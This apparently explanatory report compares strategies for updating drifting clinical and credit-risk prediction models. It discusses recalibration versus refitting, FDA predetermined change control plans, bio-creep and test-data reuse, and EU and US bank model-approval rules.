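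Davis's group had earlier tried this approach on a national model of acute kidney injury over six years. Left unchanged, the model predicted too many injuries, with only 75 occurring for every 100 predicted. This would distort comparisons between hospitals, because a hospital with average care would appear to have a quarter fewer injuries than expected. Annual retraining replaced the model five times and improved its calibration, but the model still predicted too many injuries. The surveillance system retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice, and improved calibration more, ending with 101 injuries for every 100 predicted.

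The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the update's size. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2026) reports that each annual version was a new model built on the previous year's data, while the surveillance system also drew on earlier periods. Some of the surveillance system's advantage may have come from the additional data or better timing.

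### When recent outcomes are few

Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, tested the effect of sample size directly. They used five US surveys of high school students from 2015 to 2023, with 68,682 usable responses and 6,855 reported suicide attempts. They built a logistic regression score from the 2015 responses, using 14 inputs such as bullying, short sleep and feeling sad or hopeless. The score estimates whether a student attempted suicide in the past year and doesn't predict future attempts.

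The unchanged score ranked students about equally well in all four later surveys, with an AUROC between 0.852 and 0.860, but the risks it predicted were too high in three of them. In 2017, there were about 83 attempts for every 100 it predicted.

Ma and colleagues then updated the score with small samples from each later survey and tested the results on students from other parts of the sample. They repeated this 50 times for each sample size. With 250 students, a typical sample contained only 19 to 27 attempts. A full refit on so few cases lowered the AUROC by about 0.04, and the intercept correction gave better rankings and smaller errors than the refit in all 50 repetitions for every survey. They also restrained the refit more strongly, so that it would follow the sample less closely, but this didn't solve the problem.

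The table shows how often each update brought calibration within limits that the team had set in advance, using samples of 1,000 students.

| Survey | Intercept | Intercept and slope | Full refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 88% | 84% | 22% |
| 2019 | 80% | 76% | 54% |
| 2021 | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 2023 | 76% | 66% | 70% |

With 2,000 students, the intercept correction succeeded in 92% to 100% of repetitions. In 2021 the original score was already well calibrated, and small updates mostly added noise. A score built on the 2021 survey overestimated risk in 2023 by about as much as the one built in 2015, so newer data did not guarantee improvement.

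The comparison was somewhat unfair to retraining, because the refit used only the new sample and ignored the 12,567 students behind the original score. Hospitals that retrain usually keep some older records in the training data. The score's ranking had also held up, and an intercept correction works best in that situation.

Other studies also support making the smallest correction that works. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, which used lung-transplant data, found that neither full refitting nor a closed testing procedure ever outperformed recalibration, and both often needed much more data to match it. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* reports that every kind of update to a COVID-19 survival model reduced the average calibration error by about ten percentage points, and that correcting the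 intercept alone was almost as good as correcting both the intercept and the slope. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that, in simulations with a constant event rate, updating made calibration slightly worse than leaving the model alone.

More data don't always make refitting worthwhile. Ma and colleagues cite a suicide-risk study covering about 13.1 million later visits, in which the existing model stayed stable and rebuilding it every year had no consistent advantage. The children's hospital in Perth is different because its model's calibration did decay and it gets new outcomes quickly. It sees more than 5,000 emergency visits a month, about 1,100 of which end in admission, so monthly retraining there uses far more data than a refit on two dozen suicide attempts.

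### When a small correction is not enough

An intercept correction cannot repair a bad ranking. The warning model in the hospital example has lost both sensitivity and specificity. Raising every predicted risk would catch more deteriorating patients but cause more false alarms, and lowering every predicted risk would do the reverse. No change of intercept, slope or threshold can restore both. Unless the cause is a broken data feed, the hospital will have to re-estimate at least some coefficients.

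It may not yet have the data to do so. At about 42 deteriorations a month, it would need two to three months to collect as many cases as the samples of 1,000 students contained. With samples of that size, the refitted suicide score still ranked students slightly worse than the original. The comparison is only a rough guide because hospital records and weighted surveys differ.

Elayan and colleagues simulated 2,592 combinations of drift and sample size, and their results suggest a compromise. Correcting only the intercept did poorly when the relation between inputs and outcome had changed. Also correcting the slope often beat a model built only on the new population, but its calibration was less stable. The most consistent method fitted the model to old and new data together and gave more weight to old records that resembled current patients. It estimates as many coefficients as a full refit,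 but from more cases.

A small correction can also hide a fault. Suppose a blood result stops reaching the model and every predicted risk falls. An intercept correction would correct the average predicted risk, but patients with dangerous results would still rank too low. The calibration report would look better, and staff would have less reason to check the data feed.

### Gaps between groups

Correcting only the intercept multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, even if only some people's risk has changed. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 900 men and 100 women, but the true rate is now 15% for the men and still 10% for the women. The overall rate is 14.5%, so the correction raises every prediction to 14.5%. Calibration now looks perfect for the whole population, and the predictions are nearly right for the men, but the women's predictions, which were right before, are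 too high.

Davis and colleagues looked for such effects, which they call fairness drift, in 1.7 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities. They built three models on 2013 data to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then ran the surveillance system over the next ten years of records. It could correct the models' calibration in several ways but not retrain them.

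| Model | Recalibrations | Calibration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | Stabilised | Not restored |
| Readmission | 6 | Restored | Restored |
| Pneumonia | 4 | Stabilised | Not restored |

Accuracy here is the share of patients the model classifies correctly at a fixed risk threshold. It can fall even when the predicted risks are right, for example when patients are sicker and more of them are above the threshold without having the outcome. The readmission model recovered, but its sensitivity ended up lower than at the start.

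Recalibration did not consistently reduce the gaps in accuracy between groups. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but further for Black patients. Recalibration improved accuracy in both groups without closing the gap. The gap in accuracy between women and men widened in all three original models. Recalibration returned it almost to its starting size for readmission, partly reduced it for death and made no clear difference for pneumonia.

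The original pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women, which narrowed the gap between them. Recalibration helped men more, so in later years the recalibrated model had a larger gap than the original. A hospital that judged fairness by this gap alone would have preferred the original model, even though it was less accurate for men and no better for women.

The system had no option to retrain, so the study can't show whether retraining would have done better. In the diabetes study, full retraining narrowed only one of three gaps. Women made up only about 9% of the surgical cases. Whichever update a hospital chooses, it needs to measure the result separately for each group.

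### Recalibration and refitting as investments

In *Some models are useful, but when?*, Hoffman, Salerno and Leek (2024) treat the choice between recalibration and refitting as a choice between two assets. Recalibration is quick and relatively cheap, but its result depends on the sample and may not hold up under drift. Refitting removes the worry about drift, but it still depends on the sample and can cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars for a large model.

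The framework borrows from portfolio theory, in which an investor weighs an asset's expected return against its uncertainty. The C/B rule for retraining compares only average costs. A common approximation, named after the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt, puts a price on uncertainty as well:

value = expected return − (r/2) × variance,

where r measures how much the investor dislikes risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recalibration has an expected net benefit of 10 and a variance of 36, and refitting has a benefit of 8 and a variance of 4. Someone indifferent to risk would recalibrate. With r at 0.2, recalibration is worth 6.4 and refitting 7.6, so a cautious person would refit. The choice changes at an r of 0.125.

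Refitting is the safer choice in this example, but in the suicide-score study it was by far the more erratic one with 250 students. The results differ partly because Hoffman and colleagues want unbiased statistical conclusions from data that a model has partly filled in. An earlier abstract, *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024), gives the example of estimating a treatment's effect in a clinical trial. A hospital also has to consider individual patients whom a refitted model would newly misjudge. If the hospital counts those errors and the noise from a small sample in the variance of refitting, the same formula can favour recalibration.

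## The case for changes authorised in advance

A retrained medical model may have to wait for a regulator's approval even after passing its tests. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) reports that approval can take more than a year for some AI devices. In the hospital example, the next planned update was six months away, so waiting more than a year would cancel the whole benefit of retraining.

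In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a manufacturer describes future changes to a medical device and the tests each change must pass. The FDA authorises the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then release any new version that follows the plan without another application. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in December 2022. It covers only medical devices, and banks approve changes to credit models under separate rules.

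Regulators defend the PCCP as a way to let models improve without weakening the evidence behind them. The manufacturer must still produce, and keep on file, the evidence it would have put in a new application. It also commits to the pass mark before anyone has seen the results, so it can't choose a favourable test afterwards. The PCCP could save a lot of paperwork. Carvalho and colleagues report that by the end of 2024 the FDA had approved 1,678 devices through its strictest route and received 53,315 supplementary applications for changes to them, about 32 per device.

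### The three parts of a plan

The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. It asks for the same three parts as the FDA's December 2024 version, which describes them as follows:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the manufacturer expects. It also states how often updates will happen, whether software or people will install them, and whether every site will get the same version.
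- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the criteria that a new version must meet.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, first alone and then in combination with the others.

The FDA recommends limiting plans to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a subgroup of the original patients. The agency will consider plans for fully automatic updates but suggests limiting how far these can go.

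One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the hospital's warning model. A monitor in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms. Its plan allows retraining on more data if the new version has a significantly lower false-alarm rate and its sensitivity stays within a stated non-inferiority margin of the original device's.

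### From a drift alarm to a new version

Under the December 2024 text, an update prompted by drift would go through these steps:

1. A trigger named in the plan starts the retraining. It can be observed drift, a set amount of new data or a date.
2. The manufacturer collects new data and sequesters the test set, which means that the people developing the new version have no access to it.
3. The manufacturer retrains the parts of the model that the plan allows it to change.
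4. It compares the new version with both the original device and the latest version, using the criteria in the plan. It also checks high-risk groups of patients.
5. If the new version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the result and does not release that version.
6. If the new version passes, the manufacturer releases it, updates the labelling, tells users how performance has changed and monitors the results.

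The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has a plan for returning to an earlier version.

The fifth step lets the manufacturer repeat a failed test if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable if, say, someone mislabelled a batch of test images, but every repeat gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck.

When an update fails, the old model keeps running. If that model has drifted, blocking the update protects patients from new errors but not from the existing ones. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) also doesn't require a manufacturer to update its model, and the FDA does not count it as a deviation if the manufacturer never uses the plan. A hospital whose vendor has a PCCP therefore still has to decide for itself whether to keep using a drifted model.

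### Changes outside the plan

A manufacturer cannot use a plan to change what a device is for. In the intensive care example, the manufacturer finds that a retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. It needs a new application to advertise this, because the plan included no tests of such predictions. In another example, a plan lets software that analyses skin lesions run on more smartphones, provided that their cameras meet a minimum standard. Versions for heat-sensing cameras or for patients to use themselves would each need a new application. The review *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies* likewise says that the August 2025 guidance does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of a model.

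A change can also fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer carries it out. In a third example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard (the method of establishing the right answer), so it needs a new application. This is a serious limit when drift is the reason for the update. If hospitals adopt a new definition of sepsis, this may both cause the drift and make the authorised test impossible to repeat. A PCCP is easiest to follow when patients have changed but doctors still define and measure the outcome the same way.

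Releasing a significant change that departs from the authorised plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under federal law, although the guidance itself is not binding. Selling such a device across state lines is illegal, and the FDA can seek its seizure or an injunction. A manufacturer that wants to make a different change can apply for authorisation of the modified device or a modified plan, but must wait for a decision.

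### A real update: Fibresolve version 2

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that the company IMVARIA made under a PCCP. Its Fibresolve software analyses chest CT scans to help doctors distinguish idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from more than 200 similar conditions. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second image model that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1.

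The team ran both versions on the 300 patients from the study that supported the original authorisation. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease detected, out of 83 | 34 | 37 |
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Other patients correctly classified, out of 217 | 188 | 191 |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% |

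Sensitivity rose by 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to +9.1. Specificity rose by 1.4 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +3.7. Version 2 easily met the 10-point non-inferiority margin set in the plan on both measures.

The two versions disagreed on only ten patients. Version 2 was right about six more patients overall, so it must have corrected eight errors and made two new ones. The two new errors, known as negative flips, don't appear in the headline figures. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. The evidence for an improvement is therefore weak, as the team acknowledges. Version 2 also gave version 1's answer for the 29 of 300 patients who had no measurement of vital capacity, so the comparison rests on the other 271.

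### What the margin and the old patients can show

A 10-point margin is wide for a test with a sensitivity of 41%. A version with a true sensitivity just above 31% would count as non-inferior, although it would miss about a quarter of the patients version 1 detects. The team based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance, so it reflects how uncertain the original estimate was and doesn't show that doctors would accept such a loss.

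By a rough calculation, a version that detected 30 of the 83 patients instead of 34 could still have passed the non-inferiority test. The plan also required version 2, like the original device, to show a sensitivity significantly above 30% and a specificity significantly above 80%. On all 83 patients, at the usual 5% level, the sensitivity requirement would mean at least 33 detections, making it stricter than the non-inferiority margin.

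The result was much better than the margin required, since the interval makes a loss of more than about one point unlikely in patients like these. The plan's weakness is that it would have allowed a much larger loss. A narrower margin would have been hard to test, because the number of patients needed grows with the square of the precision. Testing a 2-point margin with the same certainty would take 25 times as many patients with the disease, or about 2,000.

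Reusing the original patients makes each one their own comparison, so a difference between the versions cannot come from a difference between two groups of people. The diagnoses were also unusually reliable because surgical tissue was available for 94.7% of patients. None of the 300 patients was in the training data.

But the patients came from two US centres and enrolled in the underlying registries and trials between 2005 and 2018, so the comparison can't show how either version performs on today's patients and scanners. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say it is not a new independent validation. The comparison is also weak on small groups. Both versions detected only 11.8% of cases among patients with well-preserved lung function, so the extra inputs did not help with the mildest disease.

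The update was a planned improvement, not a response to drift. Nobody reported that version 1 had got worse, and a fixed set of old scans could not have revealed a decline. Fibresolve therefore shows that a company can use a PCCP to release a new version, but not how well a plan works when a model is failing and staff need a replacement quickly.

### Bio-creep

A margin that is acceptable for one update can do damage if a manufacturer uses it repeatedly. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and each update may lose up to 2 percentage points compared with the version before it. Five updates could lower the sensitivity to 70% without any of them exceeding the margin. The last version would miss 30% of patients with the condition instead of 20%, an increase of half.

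A series of individually acceptable updates can make a model worse. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it was tested against. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for models that a manufacturer keeps updating. An update was acceptable if it lost less than 5 points of sensitivity or specificity and improved at least one of the two. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two. Each update was acceptable, but every two successive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When the approval policy compared each version only with the previous one, both sensitivity and specificity ended well below where they started.

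Comparing each update with the original version limits the decline. With a 2-point margin, no update could take the 80% model's sensitivity below 78%, apart from errors in testing. But this comparison is a poor safeguard once the model has improved, because a later version could lose most of the gains and still beat the original. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and better. Comparing them only with the original did almost as badly as approving every version.

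The FDA recommends both comparisons, which closes most of the gap, but a model can still lose what it gained from an earlier update. Suppose the first update raises sensitivity from 80% to 88%, and each of the next five loses 2 points. The model ends at 78%, yet no version was more than 2 points below its predecessor or the original. To prevent this, a plan would also have to compare each new version with the best earlier one. Feng and colleagues test two policies that require a new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved before it. The policies also limit the risk of error across the whole series of tests. In the simulations, they controlled bio-creep without blocking many useful updates.

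US law contains a similar safeguard for competing products. Many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a PCCP, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, if one company's updates made its device perform worse, another company could use that worse version as its benchmark. A modified version can serve as the benchmark only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

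### When the original test data are out of date

The comparison with the original version assumes that the test patients still resemble the people who use the device, which may not be true after drift. Suppose that 80% of the hospital's deteriorating patients at launch were surgical and 20% were medical, but only 40% are surgical now. The invented numbers in the table show the share of deteriorating patients that each version catches.

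| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical patients | 85% | 75% |
| Medical patients | 60% | 85% |
| Original test data (80% surgical) | 80% | 77% |
| Today's patients (40% surgical) | 70% | 81% |

The new version is 11 points better on today's patients but 3 points worse on the original test data, which is outside a 2-point margin. A plan that relied on the original data would block this update, which the hospital needs. It could also approve a version that does well on the old mix of patients but badly on the new one.

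The obvious solution is to run both versions on recent patients. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data so that the results represent current patients and care. This comparison can show that an update has not made things worse, but not that the new version is good enough. The old version now catches only 70% of deteriorating patients, so a new version could catch 68% and still be within the margin. A plan for drift therefore needs a fixed minimum as well, like the one in the Fibresolve plan. It also needs separate results for each group, because the new version in the table is 10 points worse for surgical patients.

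Drift also weakens the statistical protection against bio-creep, because Feng and colleagues designed their policies for a population that does not change. If patients change but the ranking of the versions stays the same, other statistical tests can restore the protection. If the ranking keeps changing, even defining a bad approval becomes hard, since a version that looks worse this month may be better next month. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem by looking for approval rules that control errors while the population shifts.

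### Reusing test data

Good test data are expensive, so manufacturers have a reason to use the same set for several updates. But developers learn something about the test patients from each result, even a simple pass or fail. A developer who keeps the changes that pass may end up with a model that works for those patients but not for others.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), written by a team that included four FDA researchers, reports a simulation of an extreme case. The starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. A simulated developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases and kept adjusting the model in whatever direction had passed. With an ordinary significance test for each change, the process approved at least one inferior model in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that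 the AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025. The developer was trying to exploit the test, so 75% is not an estimate of what happens in practice.

A strict correction for repeated testing can prevent bad approvals, but it also blocks many good updates. The developer may choose each change based on whether the last one passed, so there is one possible first test, two possible second tests, four possible third tests and so on. That makes 2ᵀ − 1 possible tests over T rounds, or 32,767 over 15 rounds. To keep the overall risk of a bad approval below 10%, each test must reach a p-value of about 0.000003.

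The team's alternatives make better use of the same data. When an update passes, its share of the permitted error goes to later tests instead of being lost. The most effective method also requires the developer to specify in advance exactly how it would retrain the model each time. The closer the real updates stay to that procedure, the less correction they need. In a simulation with 800 test cases, 15 rounds and mostly beneficial updates, an average of two updates passed under the strict correction and 5.5 under this method. The final models had an average AUROC of 0.75 under the strict correction and 0.80 under this method. The methods ranked in the same order for a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care, though the differences were smaller.

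This is a good statistical argument for a detailed PCCP, because a manufacturer that commits to a procedure can safely test more updates on the same patients. It is a much weaker argument for a vague plan. IMVARIA had used Fibresolve's test patients once before, so the risk from reuse was small, but it would grow if the company tested versions 3, 4 and 5 on them. None of these methods corrects for differences between old patients and new ones.

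### Uptake and public information

Few manufacturers use PCCPs. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a PCCP. The researchers call this a possible "missed opportunity" and think unidentified barriers exist (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). These could include fear of legal trouble after a deviation and the difficulty of predicting changes years ahead. Use seems to be growing, since Carvalho and colleagues counted only 15 AI devices with a PCCP by the end of 2024.

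*AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after release, notes that manufacturers generally lock their models once they have authorisation. Without a PCCP, many devices may therefore not be updated at all, so low uptake doesn't necessarily mean that the FDA reviews more updates individually.

Only part of what the plans contain is public. Of the 43 plans, 90% had a public list of modifications, 83% a modification protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. Among the plans with a notification method, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% a notice in the software and 30% direct messages; some used more than one. Nurses who have learned to discount certain alerts may never see a change to the instructions.

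*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a 2026 review, examined the public summaries of 34 radiology devices with such plans. It scored them on eight items based on the FDA's guidance, and the average score was five. For nine devices, the summary did not match the FDA's database, and the reviewers resolved the discrepancy by hand. None of the summaries stated what drift would trigger retraining or described continuous performance monitoring.

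The full plans may contain triggers that the public summaries omit, because manufacturers can leave trade secrets out of the summaries. But a hospital that reads only the public documents cannot tell how much drift, if any, would lead to an update. Before buying such a device, it should ask the vendor for the trigger, the margin, the fixed minimum and the age of the test data.

### The European Union, the UK and Canada

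EU law has a similar idea but not yet a working equivalent. Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements, whenever a provider substantially modifies a high-risk AI system. It exempts changes that the provider defined in advance and documented at the first assessment. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, note that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. Until official standards settle the question, they would treat retraining as a substantial modification if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the technical documents. In their view, a triage tool built on another company's general-purpose model would also need a new assessment if that company retrained its model and the triage results changed, even if the tool's own provider did nothing.

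In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delays the AI Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices until August 2028. It also lets the European Commission limit some of those requirements where medical device law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the necessary rules.

Medical device law is a separate obstacle, because under the current Medical Device Regulation an update may count as a significant change and lead to a new assessment. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, report that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell models that never change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform that would add predetermined change control plans to the regulation. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, and Freyer and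 colleagues expect adoption in 2027 or 2028. They welcome the proposal but point out that it covers only changes a manufacturer can foresee when applying. They add that US experience shows how much a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.

In 2023 the UK's MHRA, Health Canada and the FDA jointly published five guiding principles for PCCPs. As Khan and Saeed summarise them, planned changes should be clearly defined, verifiable, based on risk and consistent with the device's original purpose. The principles describe a good plan, but a manufacturer still needs each country's regulator to authorise its plan under that country's law.

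## The case for reviewing each material change in credit models

Under a PCCP, a manufacturer can release a new version that no outsider has examined. By contrast, bank supervisors have traditionally asked that people who did not build a model examine any significant change to it before the bank relies on the new version.

One reason to review each material change is that a team that has spent a year on a new model wants to see it in use, and its bank may gain if the model makes loans look safer. Another is that, as the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) warns, estimates of loss can become too optimistic in good economic times because the available data may contain little sign of stress. A model retrained after several calm years can pass every test on recent loans and still fail in a recession. A reviewer who asks which years the data cover may catch this problem.

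### The US guidance

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with a shorter text, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to judge it objectively and have enough influence in the bank to get it changed.

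Under the guidance, staff check for drift by monitoring whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change, and by comparing its outputs with what borrowers actually did. If the gap persistently exceeds the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. It may also apply an overlay, in which staff adjust the model's output without changing the model itself.

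A bank generally validates a model before first using it. If an urgent business need forces the bank to use the model sooner, it should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider controls such as closer monitoring or limits on use. The same principles apply to a vendor's model, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

The new text is looser than the old one in several places.

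| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates | Generally staff with no role in developing or using the model | Rigour matters more than where the reviewers sit in the organisation |
| How often | A review at least once a year | Depends on the model, its use and how often it changes |
| Results outside the bank's limits | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment is warranted | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment may be warranted |

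SR 26-2 lists the frequency and scope of changes among the factors that affect when to validate, but it doesn't say that every material change needs a new validation before use. A cautious bank will treat a retrained model as a new one, while another could read the text as allowing it to validate later.

The guidance itself is not enforceable, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers traditional statistical models and other AI but excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. A bank that uses a language model to summarise loan applications therefore has to work out suitable controls from its own risk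 policies.

### Capital models and lending models

Supervisors have firmer powers over the models that determine how much capital a bank needs. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses when loans go bad. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank may calculate this requirement with its own models, whose estimates determine a risk weight for each loan. A €200,000 mortgage with a risk weight of 20% counts as €40,000 of risk-weighted assets, and at the basic minimum of 8% the bank needs €3,200 of capital for it. If a new model lowers the risk weight to 15%, the bank needs only €2,400. Banks therefore benefit financially from models that estimate low risk, which is a strong reason for someone outside the bank to check the models.

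A lending model helps decide who gets a loan and at what price. If it is wrong, the lender turns away creditworthy people or lends others more than they can repay. An error in a capital model harms applicants less directly, but it can leave the bank with too little capital to survive a recession. Calibration is crucial in a capital model because the capital requirement depends on the size of the estimated risks. To choose between applicants, a lender also needs a model that ranks them accurately by risk.

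The EU approval rules below apply to changes in capital models, but not to changes in models used only for lending decisions. However, banks are also expected under EU law to use their internal capital ratings when they approve credit, so one model may be used for both. The US guidance applies to both kinds of model.

### Which changes need approval in the EU

EU law sorts changes to capital models into three groups. A bank needs its supervisor's approval for a material change. It must tell the supervisor about some smaller changes at least two months ahead, which gives the supervisor time to object and reclassify them as material. It can report the rest afterwards, at least once a year.

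The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed banking standards for the EU, wants to stop requiring approval for many changes. *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) would require approval if a change lowers credit risk-weighted assets by at least 1.5% across the whole banking group, or by at least 15% for the loans that the model covers. A smaller fall of at least 5% for those loans would require two months' notice.

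Suppose a bank has €200 billion of risk-weighted assets for credit, including €40 billion from its mortgage model. In the first four rows of the table, only the size of the effect matters.

| Effect of the new mortgage model | Change in the bank's total | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 4%, or €1.6 billion | −0.8% | Report it afterwards |
| Falls by 6%, or €2.4 billion | −1.2% | Give two months' notice |
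| Falls by 8%, or €3.2 billion | −1.6% | Get approval |
| Rises by 10%, or €4 billion | +2.0% | Report it afterwards |
| Falls by 4%, and a neural network replaces a simple regression | −0.8% | Get approval |

The last row needs approval because the draft treats some changes as fundamental whatever their size. They include:

- replacing a simple model with a much more complex one, or the reverse
- switching between the bank's own default records and external or pooled ones
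- fundamentally changing how the model ranks borrowers or spreads them across risk grades
- significantly changing which loans count as in default
- switching to a different kind of method for estimating losses in a downturn.

Most routine maintenance would need only notification. A bank would give two months' notice before adding an input or changing the weight of an existing one, unless the change fundamentally alters the ranking or crosses a threshold. It could report a recalibration afterwards if it only adds the latest year of data, but would need to give notice before dropping years from the calibration data or adding older ones. It would also need to give notice before making its own validation more lenient, for example by removing a test, but could report stricter validation afterwards.

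The draft has two weaknesses. Each bank decides how much reordering of borrowers counts as fundamental, and the thresholds compare a new version with the one just before it, which raises the problem of bio-creep again. A bank must not split one change into smaller pieces, and it must combine changes of the same kind. But four unrelated updates in successive years, each lowering the mortgage figure by 4%, would together lower it by about 15% without any of them crossing the approval threshold. The supervisor would see all four in the bank's reports and could intervene at any time, but someone would have to add them up to notice the total.

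The Council of the European Union's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026) records that the EBA sent the draft to the European Commission on 30 March 2026. The draft takes effect only after the Commission adopts and publishes it in the EU's Official Journal. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have done so, which would leave the 2014 rules in force.

### The cost of waiting for approval

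Banks told the EBA that some approvals had taken several years. The consultant Thiele puts the typical wait at 12 to 18 months or more in *Less & Faster IRB Model Changes*. Banks and their consultants have an interest in faster approval, and neither source gives an average based on actual applications. But in a statement published with the draft, the EBA (2026) acknowledged that long approval times had delayed banks in correcting faults as well as making improvements.

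A delay can therefore work against the purpose of the review. Suppose the mortgage model has drifted and a corrected version would raise the €40 billion figure by 5%. While the bank waits, it holds about €160 million too little capital, unless it voluntarily sets aside more or the supervisor demands a temporary addition. A 5% rise doesn't cross any of the draft's thresholds, but the bank would still have to wait if the correction involved a fundamental redesign.

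Reviews also take up supervisors' time. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, investigated internal models 74 times in 2025. According to ECB (2026), banks' requests for approval prompted more than 90% of these investigations. Some of the requests were for changes that the ECB had told banks to make. A supervisor that spends nearly all its investigation time on models that banks want to change has little left for drifting models that banks leave unchanged.

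### The supervisors' reply

The EBA chose to keep prior approval for fundamental changes and drop it for most others. Banks had asked it to go further and use the effect on risk-weighted assets as the main test. The EBA calculated that relying on the thresholds alone would have removed about 70% of the material changes of the previous three years, which it considered excessive. A redesigned model may produce nearly the same risk-weighted assets as the old one today but very different ones in a recession, so a threshold measured on current data can miss the most important changes.

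Banks also wanted lighter treatment for routine recalibration, partly because machine-learning models may need frequent updates, but the EBA refused to exempt it. The EBA argues that credit risk, unlike market risk, is not supposed to change often, so a model's parameters should generally be stable. A bank that keeps updating its model should find out why. The case for monthly retraining at the children's hospital in Perth is nearly the opposite, but that hospital learns its outcomes far sooner than a lender does.

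The ECB has gone further by changing when it reviews material changes. In *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025), it promised faster approvals without lower standards, and the new process began on 1 October 2026. A bank can now put a material change into use soon after it submits a complete application, provided its internal control function has first credibly confirmed that the new model meets the rules. The ECB may investigate later, and in sensitive cases it can still make the bank wait.

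Until an on-site investigation has assessed the new model, a floor keeps risk weights from falling below 98% of their current level. In the example, the new model lowers the mortgage figure from €40 billion to €36.8 billion, but the bank must still count at least €39.2 billion. It therefore saves €64 million of capital at first instead of €256 million. If the new model raises the figure, the floor has no effect and the bank can use the more cautious estimate immediately.

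Independent review before use therefore continues, but banks now do more of it themselves. This is reasonable if their validators are good at their job. The ECB thinks they have improved, but it is judging its own work, because it credits its 2016 to 2021 review of internal models and a related EBA programme. Neither the ECB nor the EBA reports how many serious faults prior review used to catch, so it is hard to know how much protection the change removes.

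### What a bank does while the new model waits

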